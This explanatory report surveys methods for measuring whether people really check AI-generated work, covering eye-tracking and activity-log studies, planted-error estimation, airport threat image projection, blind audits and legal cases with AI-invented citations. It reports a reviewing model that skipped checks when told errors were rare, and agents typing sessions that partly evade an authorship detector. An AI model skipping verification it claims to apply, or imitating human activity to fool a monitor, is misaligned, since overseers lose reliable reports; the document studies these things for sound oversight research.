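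Khojah and colleagues used both measures to test whether people review code differently if they think AI wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations and gave each of them four Python files to review as pull requests. Seven regions of the code carried a label for some participants but not others. The label named a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. People had written all of the code, so any difference in behaviour came from the label.

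Reviewers looked longer at code with the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on the 25-line region, but the difference was small for very short regions. The length of their saccades hardly changed. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had spent more time on it without being more thorough.

That conclusion relies heavily on saccade length as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a difficult function three times, with the same short jumps each time, has arguably been more thorough than someone who reads it once. The label may also have given people an extra task. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, so they may have spent some of the additional time comparing it with the code.

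The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped people catch more errors. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who fixated longer on buggy code also found more bugs. Looking longer may have helped them find the bugs, or they may have looked longer because they had already found one.

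Gaze also can't easily show which errors a reviewer was looking for. Twelve participants said they judged AI-labelled code by different criteria. One test manager trusted AI more than people on logic but expected its code to be of poorer quality, while others expected AI to make more logical mistakes. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished participants who changed their criteria from those who didn't. Two people could look at the migration for the same length of time, one checking whether it loses data and the other checking whether the variable names follow the team's conventions.

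Gaze is more informative when a check involves comparing two things. Participants who treated the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code, while those who used it as documentation tended to read it before the code. If a reviewer's eyes moved repeatedly between the migration and a list of the old table's columns, the reviewer was probably looking for missing columns. These eye movements are far better evidence than the total time spent on the file, though the reviewer could still have overlooked the phone numbers.

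### Confidence, activity and finding the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured whether people found a coding agent's errors. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a silent error in two, and made a blatant error in two. Silent errors passed the tests supplied with the task, while blatant errors failed them and triggered a comment explaining the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did the other three.

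Participants had to pass the supplied tests before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers recorded their typing, mouse movements, gaze and heart rate.

In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code silently ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Of these three tests, only the last counts here as a check for the refund error. Reading the code closely could also have exposed it.

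The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent errors. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that could reveal the error. Participants recognised the error in 30 of these 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors without such a check, for a total of 28 of the 71 (39%).

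The table compares tasks where people fixed the silent error with tasks where they did not. The percentages for extra checking and revealing evidence come from the counts above.

| Measure | Error fixed (28 tasks) | Error not fixed (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Average confidence, second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
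| Did some extra checking | 100% | 86% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 93% | 21% |
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had fixed the error. In 79% of the tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Knowing that someone did extra checking helps only slightly more, since it raises the chance they fixed the error from 39% to 43%. Knowing that they produced evidence that could reveal the error raises it to 74%.

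An activity log would be much more useful if it showed which tests could expose errors. Dissanayake and colleagues could identify those tests because they had planted the errors and knew which inputs would reveal them. A manager reading the log of an ordinary review doesn't know what errors the code has, if any. But a team can decide beforehand which errors it fears most. If it fears that a migration will lose phone numbers, it can search the log for a test that compared them before and after. It can also record the inputs and outputs of each test, so that if a bug turns up later, someone can see whether any of the tests could have exposed it.

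Even running the right test doesn't guarantee that the person understood the result. In five of the 35 tasks, participants had evidence of the error in front of them and didn't recognise it. A log of those sessions would show that the participant ran a good test and then approved the faulty code.

### Time, pauses and practice

People took almost twice as long on the tasks in which they fixed the silent error. Some of that difference must be time spent correcting the code and testing it again, so we can't infer from the extra five minutes how much longer a person needs to spend to find an error.

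Comparing the tasks also suggests that reviews shouldn't be judged by their length. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts and spent an average of 6.1 minutes on that task, the shortest average of the six tasks. In another task, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on it, but only one in 12 fixed the error.

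Participants who fixed the error spent more of their time not typing. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, but they would look less active in a keystroke log. The gaze results were contradictory. Across all participants, there were fewer fixations per minute in the tasks where they fixed the error. But among the 16 participants who fixed one silent error and not the other, the rate was higher in the task where they fixed it. Heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

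A bodily signal that tracks performance in programming without AI may also stop tracking it when programmers have AI help. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) measured students' brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Skin conductance correlated with performance when the students programmed without AI, but not when they had an AI assistant. An employer who calibrated a wristband on unaided programmers could therefore draw the wrong conclusions about people who review an agent's work.

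Self-rated thoroughness was more useful than confidence, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. The 16 participants with one success and one failure rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Differences between people's ratings didn't reliably match differences in what they did. People also gave the ratings after they had finished, so finding a bug could itself have made them feel more thorough.

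Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. By the second round they had seen their first-round results, and several said they had become more suspicious. But they did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, so they seem to have improved by choosing better tests and understanding the results better. A log that recorded only whether each person did an extra check would not have shown the improvement.

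Blatant errors may have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when the task just before it had a blatant one, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a reviewer's detection rate (d) can change within an hour, and a log of one careful review is weak evidence about the next review.

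The tasks were short and the stakes were low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. A professional reviewing a real migration might do better, or might do worse because there is far more code to understand. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the error, so the 39% figure measures how people did on these six errors rather than their general ability to oversee agents.

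### Logging the check itself

Some tools ask people to mark the parts they have checked and record how they did it. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, describe InkSync, a text editor in which a language model suggests changes to a document. It deals with possible factual errors in three stages:

1. Warn: the editor displays a warning when a suggested change would add new information.
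2. Verify: before accepting the change, the author can ask for search queries that would help to check it, open them in a search engine, and mark the change "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure".
3. Audit: the author or another person can later view the finished document with all the AI-written text highlighted, and mark each piece in the same way.

Unlike an authorship label, this method attaches a judgement to each part. It depends on the model detecting when it has added something new. GPT-4's labels for this matched the researchers' on 97.5% of a sample of 200 changes.

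Laban and colleagues tested the stages with 35 people who had five minutes to adapt a travel agency's email for a customer. The researchers instructed the model to make about half of its suggestions inaccurate. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions out of the email without the first two stages and 43.5% with them. When someone also audited the result, the two people together prevented or detected 73%.

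The improvement is large, but the warnings may not explain all of it. Participants seem to have done the task without warnings first, so they may have learned to distrust the model before the warnings appeared. The percentages also cover only inaccurate suggestions, so they don't show whether the warnings made people reject more of the accurate ones.

The log gives a better idea of how much participants checked than most records do. They began an average of 2.1 verifications per email, while the model suggested 6.2 changes, so they verified at most about a third of the changes. Each verification took 44 seconds on average, so verifying all 6.2 would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes, leaving almost no time to write the email.

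InkSync's "Verified" label doesn't show what kind of error the person ruled out. In an earlier experiment with the same editor, one email recommended a zoo that had permanently closed in 2017. An author could find such a zoo's old website and mark the recommendation "Verified" after checking only that the zoo had existed. A record of the pages the author opened would let a colleague notice the problem.

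### Certificates for the writing process

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Humanly, a writing platform that records the whole process of producing a document. A teacher or conference chair can set the rules, such as how much AI help to allow. The platform then logs 27 kinds of activity, including typing, deleting, pasting, asking the AI assistant for help and leaving the page. At the end, it issues a signed certificate with the rules, a summary of where the text came from and a replay of the session.

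Humanly also tries to detect whether an AI agent did the typing. In a test on 17 sessions by people and 20 by an agent, its detector flagged 85% of the agent's sessions and none of the people's. However, 17 sessions are too few to show that it rarely flags people by mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human sessions would still flag none of the 17 about one time in six.

Zhu and colleagues say that a certificate covers only what happened inside the platform. A writer can retype text from a chatbot open on another device. When someone leaves the page, the log records that they left and when they returned, but not where they went.

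That gap matters even more for checking than for authorship, because people often have to leave a document to check it. A lawyer looks up a case in a legal database, and a researcher opens the original paper. Humanly's log doesn't distinguish these trips from visits to a chatbot or a video site, and the platform treats frequent exits as one of its five warning signs. That makes sense for an exam, but it could make someone who looks up every citation look suspicious, while someone who accepts every AI suggestion without leaving the page would not trigger the warning. InkSync avoids some of this ambiguity by opening the search itself and recording which part of the text it was for.

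In a survey, 30 people who read Humanly's certificates rated them an average of 4.36 out of 5 on questions about fairness and trust in the evidence. This shows that readers find the certificates convincing, but not that they can draw correct conclusions from them. The 30 writers were less enthusiastic, averaging 3.73 on their own set of questions, and some were uneasy about having their work recorded in such detail.

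### Gaming and surveillance

People can change their behaviour to suit what a log measures. If a team requires at least 30 minutes for every review of a migration, a reviewer can open the page, do something else and approve after half an hour. The rule may make some people read more carefully, but it also removes evidence, because careless reviews no longer stand out as short ones. Scrolling and keystrokes are just as easy to fake, and a reviewer could have an agent open every file and run the tests. Humanly's detector missed three of the 20 agent sessions, even though none of the 20 used an agent that someone had repeatedly tuned to evade it.

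As with signed statements, specific results are harder to fake than signs of effort, so a team that wants to prevent gaming should ask for the output of particular checks and ignore how busy the reviewer looked.

This also reduces the harm to reviewers who, like many in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, rely mostly on their own reasoning. If managers reward visible activity, these reviewers must either perform extra actions to look diligent or accept records that look poor. Either way, the log becomes less accurate and they have less time to think.

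Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. A detailed log can reveal when someone takes breaks, how quickly they type and what they copy, and a wristband can reveal health information. Zhu and colleagues warn that recording could turn into routine surveillance, and that institutions might use certificates as a shortcut to discipline. They say writers should know what the platform records, who can see it and how long it is kept, and that institutions need an appeals process. The privacy objection is stronger for heart rate and skin conductance, because employers would collect very personal data that hasn't reliably shown whether anyone found the errors in an agent's code.

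Managers can also use logs in ways that encourage people to check less. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. An organisation can use such data to notice when reviewers are working too fast to have read the files, but reviewers who are shown their speed may conclude that they should go faster.

Ordinary records are unfair to careful reviewers because they don't distinguish someone who approved silently after a two-hour trial run from someone who pressed the button without looking. A log would show the difference. Colleagues could also see from the log that a part had been checked and work on another. After a failure, the team could use it to help find out whether the reviewer skipped the check or the check was too weak.

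A team can get most of these benefits without watching reviewers continuously, counting their keystrokes or ranking them. It can save the tests and searches that reviewers run, attach them to the parts of the work they concern, and let reviewers correct the record before anyone else relies on it. The organisation may be more reluctant than its reviewers to keep a detailed log, since the log can also show customers and courts that the organisation knew nobody was checking. ProPublica's evidence against Cigna came largely from spreadsheets the company used to track its own doctors.

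## Can planted errors measure how much is being checked?

Activity logs rarely show how many errors a reviewer missed. To find out, an organisation can insert known mistakes into the work its reviewers check, as *Looks Fine to Me* did in its experiment, and measure the share they catch. This share is a direct estimate of d, the detection rate.

### Counting bugs like fish

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is tagged. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits Harlan Mills with the idea of estimating the number of bugs in a program by adding more. Mills probably set out the method in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*, which *Publications of H.D. Mills* (2017) lists as an IBM technical report from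 July 1970.

Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a batch of AI-written changes. Its reviewers catch 12 of them, so d is 0.6, and they also find nine real errors. If they are equally good at finding both, then

real errors in total = real errors found / d = 9 / 0.6 = 15

and they have missed six.

Twenty planted errors is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.36 to 0.81, so the total could be between 11 and 25, and the number missed between 2 and 16. These ranges are too narrow, because luck also affects how many of the real errors the reviewers found. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method.

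An example in the 1977 report shows how much finding one more or one fewer planted error can change the estimate. A program has 80 bugs, and someone adds 20 more. A tester finds 25 bugs. If five of those are planted, the estimate of the original bugs is 80, which is correct. If six are planted, it falls to 63, and if four are planted, it rises to 105.

### Are planted errors as easy to find as real ones?

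The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the nine real errors they found came from about 30, so they missed about 21 rather than six.

One remedy in the 1977 report is to sort the errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. Suppose the reviewers caught nine of ten easy planted errors and three of ten hard ones. If six of the nine real errors they found were easy and three were hard, the estimated total of real errors is about 17. If three were easy and six were hard, it is about 23. The simple method gives 15 in both cases. But someone has to judge how hard each real error was to find after a reviewer has found it, which is not easy to do fairly.

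Even in simple work, the share of planted errors caught can depend heavily on their type. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs against company filings. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. In the reviews where the model could look up between one and nine lines of the filings, it caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, perhaps because these left the same number in the brief twice. For each of the other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period, it caught only 44% to 67%. Someone who planted only figures from other companies would have greatly overestimated d.

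AI systems may also make mistakes that their reviewers are especially likely to miss, for instance because the reviewer relies on a similar AI tool. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this with a ratio:

miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

If a reviewer misses 60% of the agent's own errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 1.5, and the planted errors overstate how well the reviewer catches the agent's own. Ghanem proposes this ratio as a measure but has not yet tried it on reviewers.

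To calculate the ratio, a team needs a collection of mistakes its agent has made. It could also plant these mistakes, for example by disguising last year's faulty migration and resubmitting it. They are probably more realistic than invented errors, but they still aren't a fair sample, because the team knows only about mistakes that somebody eventually found.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Their version, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the principle is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described systems for American airports that would store each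 screener's responses and download them every three months for the aviation authority.

For a long time there was little evidence that screeners' scores on projected images reflected their ability to detect real threats. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real weapons through security. It found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset of about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It found that screeners' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Planted threats can therefore measure detection ability, even though the images are imperfect.

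Each screener had to see about 100 images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance. To be informative, the scores also required images hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from bad ones.

Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew with the number of images roughly as a standard formula predicts:

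new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. With 20 images instead of 100, reliability falls to about 0.32. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for an individual, takes about 170 images, and 0.9 takes nearly 390. Code reviewers may vary more or less than screeners, but a team that ranks its developers on 20 planted errors each is probably ranking them mostly by luck. The team can still pool the results, since ten reviewers with ten planted errors each would give its average d to within about 0.1.

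### Why rare errors get missed

Planted errors can change the behaviour they measure, because people search differently when there is more to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for targets in mock X-rays of luggage. When targets were rarer, the volunteers spent less time searching and missed a larger share of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In experiments where at most one image in ten contains a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

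Suppose one part in 100 of an agent's work contains an error, and a team plants enough errors to raise this to ten in 100 for a month. The reviewers may start looking harder and catch 60%. When the month ends and errors become rare again, d may fall while the team still relies on the 60% figure.

The team could avoid this by planting errors continuously at a low rate, so that every review happens under the same conditions. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of the bag images contained a projected threat. At that rate, a reviewer has to examine about 3,400 parts to encounter 100 planted errors. A screener can get through that many bags fairly quickly, but a developer who reviews ten parts a day would need well over a year.

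Even permanent planting may not help with kinds of error that nobody plants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. But if reviewers adjust to each kind of error separately, as the researchers suggest, planting off-by-one mistakes won't keep them alert for lost phone numbers.

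Researchers have had mixed success in making people better at finding rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven methods, and only one helped. That method added short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* lists some methods that worked in other studies, such as letting people correct their last answer and having different people search for different targets. In code review, one person might look only for bugs that lose data and another only for security flaws.

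Studies disagree on whether using two people helps. Pairing searchers was one of the methods that failed for Wolfe and colleagues, but pairs missed fewer targets than individuals in a laboratory version of mammogram reading. A team that adds a second reviewer should therefore measure whether doing so helps.

### Did the reviewer skip it or miss it?

A reviewer with a d of 0.35 might have read everything but understood little of it, or read about a third of it closely. Planting both blatant and subtle errors can help separate how much the reviewer read from how well they spot errors.

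Suppose that anyone who reads a part will catch a blatant error in it, such as a migration that deletes the whole customer table. The reviewers catch 14 of 20 of these, so they seem to have read about 70% of the parts. They also catch seven of 20 subtle errors, such as a migration that drops phone numbers only for customers with two accounts. That is 35% of all the subtle errors, but half of those in the parts they read:

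skill = share of subtle errors caught / coverage = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5

Reviewers probably need more time or less work if coverage is the problem, but if it's skill, they may need training, better tests or someone who knows the database. With only 20 errors of each kind, the 95% interval for skill runs from roughly 26% to 97%, which is far too wide for a firm answer. Using 200 of each kind would narrow it to about 41% to 62% if the proportions stayed the same.

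The calculation fails when people skim. People who skim every file may notice 70% of the blatant errors and 35% of the subtle ones, the same counts as for people who read 70% of the files properly and never open the rest. The formula would give 70% coverage for both groups.

Planting two obvious errors in each file can reveal the difference. The table shows what to expect on average from ten files if the reviewers catch 14 of the 20 errors.

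| Errors caught in the file | Reads 7 files, skips 3 | Skims all 10 files |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 files | 4.9 files |
| One | 0 files | 4.2 files |
| Neither | 3 files | 0.9 files |

If a reviewer caught only one planted error in each of several files, that would suggest skimming. The pattern will be less clear in practice, because a reviewer who finds one blatant error may read the rest of the file more carefully, or may send it back without reading further. The planted errors also have to be ones that can be caught only by reading the file. If a planted error deletes the customer table and makes the automated tests fail, catching it shows only that someone looked at the test results.

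Lijo's experiment could separate coverage from skill directly, because the software logged every line of the filings that the reviewing model looked up. Lijo told the model that 3% of drafts contained an error, although 30% did. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo told it the true rate, it checked every brief and let no errors through.

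The model fixed the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so every miss came from a gap in coverage rather than a lack of skill. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. With it, the model called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews but checked nothing in those reviews. People may behave differently, and these briefs were much easier to check than a migration, because a reviewer who found the right line had little left to work out.

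### When a reviewer never corrects anything

A team that doesn't want to plant errors can look at how often its reviewers correct real ones. If a share e of items contains an error and the reviewer catches a share d of those, each item has a probability of ed of leading to a true correction, meaning one that fixes an actual error. If errors occur independently, the chance of no true corrections in n items is

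(1 − ed)ⁿ

| Error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | No corrections in 50 items | No corrections in 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 49% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 0.7 | 93% | 50% |
| Any | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Fifty approvals in a row without a correction are poor evidence that a reviewer isn't checking. If 2% of the items contain errors, 500 such approvals in a row are very strong evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than 70% of the errors. But if the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, a reviewer who does catch 70% has about an even chance of approving all 500 without a correction.

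Ghanem argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing. That conclusion is reasonable after 500 items at a 2% error rate, but not after 50. Clustered errors also make long stretches without a correction more likely. If one bad template causes ten faulty migrations in the same week, the other weeks may contain nothing to correct.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of d when the reviewer has made some corrections. At an error rate of 2%, 500 items should contain about ten errors, so a reviewer who fixes four of them is catching about 40%. False alarms that undo good work shouldn't count as corrections, nor should changes of taste, such as renaming something.

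All this requires knowing e, and the reviewer's own corrections can't supply it. Someone else has to look for the errors that got through.

### Auditing approved work

In a blind re-audit, a team picks approved items at random and gives them to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first reviewer's comments. Suppose the first reviewer examined 500 items and correctly fixed errors in six, or 1.2%. The second reviewer audited 250 of the approved items and found errors in two, or 0.8%. About 2% of the items therefore had errors to begin with, and the first reviewer caught about 60% of them.

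This estimate uses real errors, so it doesn't depend on planted errors being realistic. But it is very rough, because two errors in 250 items are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.9%, which puts d between roughly 0.3 and 0.9. Errors that the auditor also misses make the first reviewer look better than they are, and the two are likely to miss the same errors if both rely on the same AI tool.

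The 1977 report describes a variant, credited to M. Hyman, in which two people examine the same work separately. If one finds 10 errors, the other finds 12, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 12 / 6, or 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain that neither found. The estimate will be too low if some errors are easy for everyone to find, because the two lists then overlap too much. It will be too high if the two people look for different kinds of error.

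The error rate may be above zero even if audits find no errors. If the true rate is q, the chance that n audits all find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n. So after 100 audits with no errors, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%, and after 300, below about 1%.

Lijo applies this rule to the decision to stop checking AI drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and letting it through is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 0.85%, and a person needs 352 clean audits in a row to be confident that the rate is that low.

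In Lijo's experiment, another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors in 140 briefs. That puts its error rate below about 2.1%, less than the 4.5% at which checking would have been worthwhile in that set-up, and Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. But the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 independent audits would be. Lijo also had a program that compared every brief with the correct figures, which most teams don't have. If an auditor catches only 60% of errors, 300 audits that find none put the error rate below about 1.7%, rather than the 1% they would if the auditor caught every error.

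The limit is much looser for any one kind of change. If one change in ten is a migration, a random sample of 300 changes includes about 30 migrations. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate for migrations is probably below about 10%. A team that worries mainly about migrations should audit more of them. It should also restart the count when it switches to a new model, since the old audits covered a different system's work.

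### What about one particular line?

Planted errors and audits measure how well a reviewer or team checks a class of work, but they can't show whether anyone read a particular line, such as line 43 of a migration script. A reviewer who catches only 10% of planted migration errors may still have studied that script because it looked odd.

Planting an error in line 43 itself doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the original line. If they miss the error, they may have skipped the line or read it without noticing anything wrong. If they catch it, they evidently looked at the planted version, but somebody then has to restore the original, which the reviewer may never have examined.

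A colleague can use d in the earlier formula for the odds that approved work is correct, to help decide how much to trust an approval. The formula also needs f, the rate of false alarms, so a team has to include parts that it knows are correct. Without them, a reviewer who objects to everything will get a perfect score.

### Keeping planted errors under control

A gun planted in an airport screening test is only a projected image. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a projection, and the screener examines the bag again without it. A planted bug is real code and will do damage if it reaches customers. If a team plants 500 bugs a year, its reviewers miss 40% of them, and the process for removing missed bugs fails one time in 100, the team will release an average of two planted bugs a year.

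A team would be safer planting errors in a copy of the change that nobody can merge, and keeping a list of them where the reviewers can't see it. If the errors have to go into the real pull request, an automatic check should block the merge until they are gone. After removing the errors, the team should run the tests again, since the removal can introduce another mistake. The team should never plant a destructive command where an agent could run it as soon as someone approves it.

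Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. An estimated 34% of the images looked wrong in some way, after correcting for how they were sampled. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images of bags.

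A planted bug might stand out because its style differs from the surrounding code or because it comes from an unfamiliar account. If a reviewer recognises 40% of planted errors as fakes and catches half of the rest by proper checking, the measured detection rate, d, is 0.7, but the reviewer catches only 50% of real errors. Ghanem recommends keeping the planted errors secret and changing them regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images every year.

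Reviewers have more reason to hunt for fakes if their pay or job depends on the score. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, and European rules require extra training for those who score too low. Such consequences can distract reviewers, and they can also be unfair, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average has about a 13% chance of catching fewer than half of 20 planted ones. The screeners knew that fakes were planted, and a team can likewise tell its reviewers that it plants errors and show them what they missed, without using a score from so few errors to discipline anyone.

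## How do courts find out whether a lawyer checked an AI draft?

Since 2023, many briefs have cited cases that an AI system invented. These citations work much like errors planted to test whether someone is checking. An invented case is strong evidence that nobody checked that citation, because the check is easy. Anyone who looks it up in a legal database will usually find nothing or a different case, and a lawyer who discovered that would be very unlikely to leave the citation in.

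A real citation in a brief is almost no evidence that anyone looked it up. Suppose an AI system invents one citation in 50, and lawyers look up a random half of its citations and delete 98% of the invented ones they look up. If a judge finds an invented case in a brief, the chance that someone had looked it up falls from 50% to about 2%. If the case is real, the chance stays at 50%, because the citation would be in the brief whether or not anyone had looked it up.

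A whole brief without invented cases is somewhat better evidence of checking than a single genuine citation. Suppose half of all lawyers look up every citation, the other half look up none, and the AI system invents one citation in 50. If all 40 citations in a brief are genuine, the chance that its lawyer looked them up rises from 50% to about 69%. If the system invents only one in 1,000, the chance rises to just 51%, so clean briefs become weaker evidence of checking as AI improves.

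Catching other mistakes takes more than a lookup. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends reading each case and using a citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overturned or weakened it. If the brief wrongly concedes a point, probably only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice.

### How many cases have come to light

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States because US court records are easier to get. More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve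 people representing themselves.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases where the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although the database includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Other counts use different rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 decisions and 797 decisions, respectively. For England and Wales, Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists searching published judgments found at least 25 affected cases this year.

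Charlotin's quarterly count has fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. If that is right, the fall doesn't show that lawyers are checking more, because a lawyer who checks nothing will also file fewer invented cases when the AI invents fewer. All the counts leave out errors that nobody caught, and judges are probably less likely to catch a subtle misreading of a real case than a case that doesn't exist.

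### Reconstructing a check from emails

A court that finds an invented case still has to work out who should have looked it up. The English High Court did this in unusual detail in the case of Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man who had challenged the London borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed his application. Sarah Forey, then a trainee barrister, had written and signed his legal argument on the instructions of a charity, Haringey Law Centre.

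In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) says that five of the cases Forey cited did not exist. The reference number for one of them belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote that the law requires councils to house people during a review, but the statute says only that they "may". Someone would have had to read the statute to catch that mistake, because looking up the cases would not have exposed it.

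The council's solicitor reported in February 2025 that the five cases could not be found. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, asked Forey for copies that day and several times afterwards, but none arrived. In March Hussain sent the council an email that called the errors "cosmetic".

At the first hearing, the judge had little evidence beyond that email and Forey's account. Forey said that she kept copies of cases in a box and had dragged the reference from her own list, though she later denied mentioning photocopies. The judge replied that nobody can photocopy a case that doesn't exist. He could not tell whether she had used AI, but found that she had included the cases without caring whether they were real. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

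Before two higher-ranking judges considered the lawyers' conduct, the parties waived legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The judges could therefore read the law centre's internal emails and call notes. These showed that Forey had drafted the March email, and that Hussain's supervisor, Victor Amadigwe, had told Hussain to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. The judges cleared Hussain, who had appeared from the earlier documents to have written the email.

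Amadigwe admitted that the law centre did not check barristers' citations, because it had never occurred to anyone there that a barrister would cite cases that don't exist. This established that nobody at the law centre had looked up the cases before the complaint. The emails showed who had asked questions after it. Forey said that nobody had supervised her written work for much of her training, but her chambers disputed this.

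The judges still couldn't establish where the cases came from. Forey had deleted her list on a senior colleague's advice. She denied using AI tools, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges noticed that the argument used the American spelling "emphasized", while Forey's correspondence used the English one. The difference is a clue about who or what wrote the passage, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

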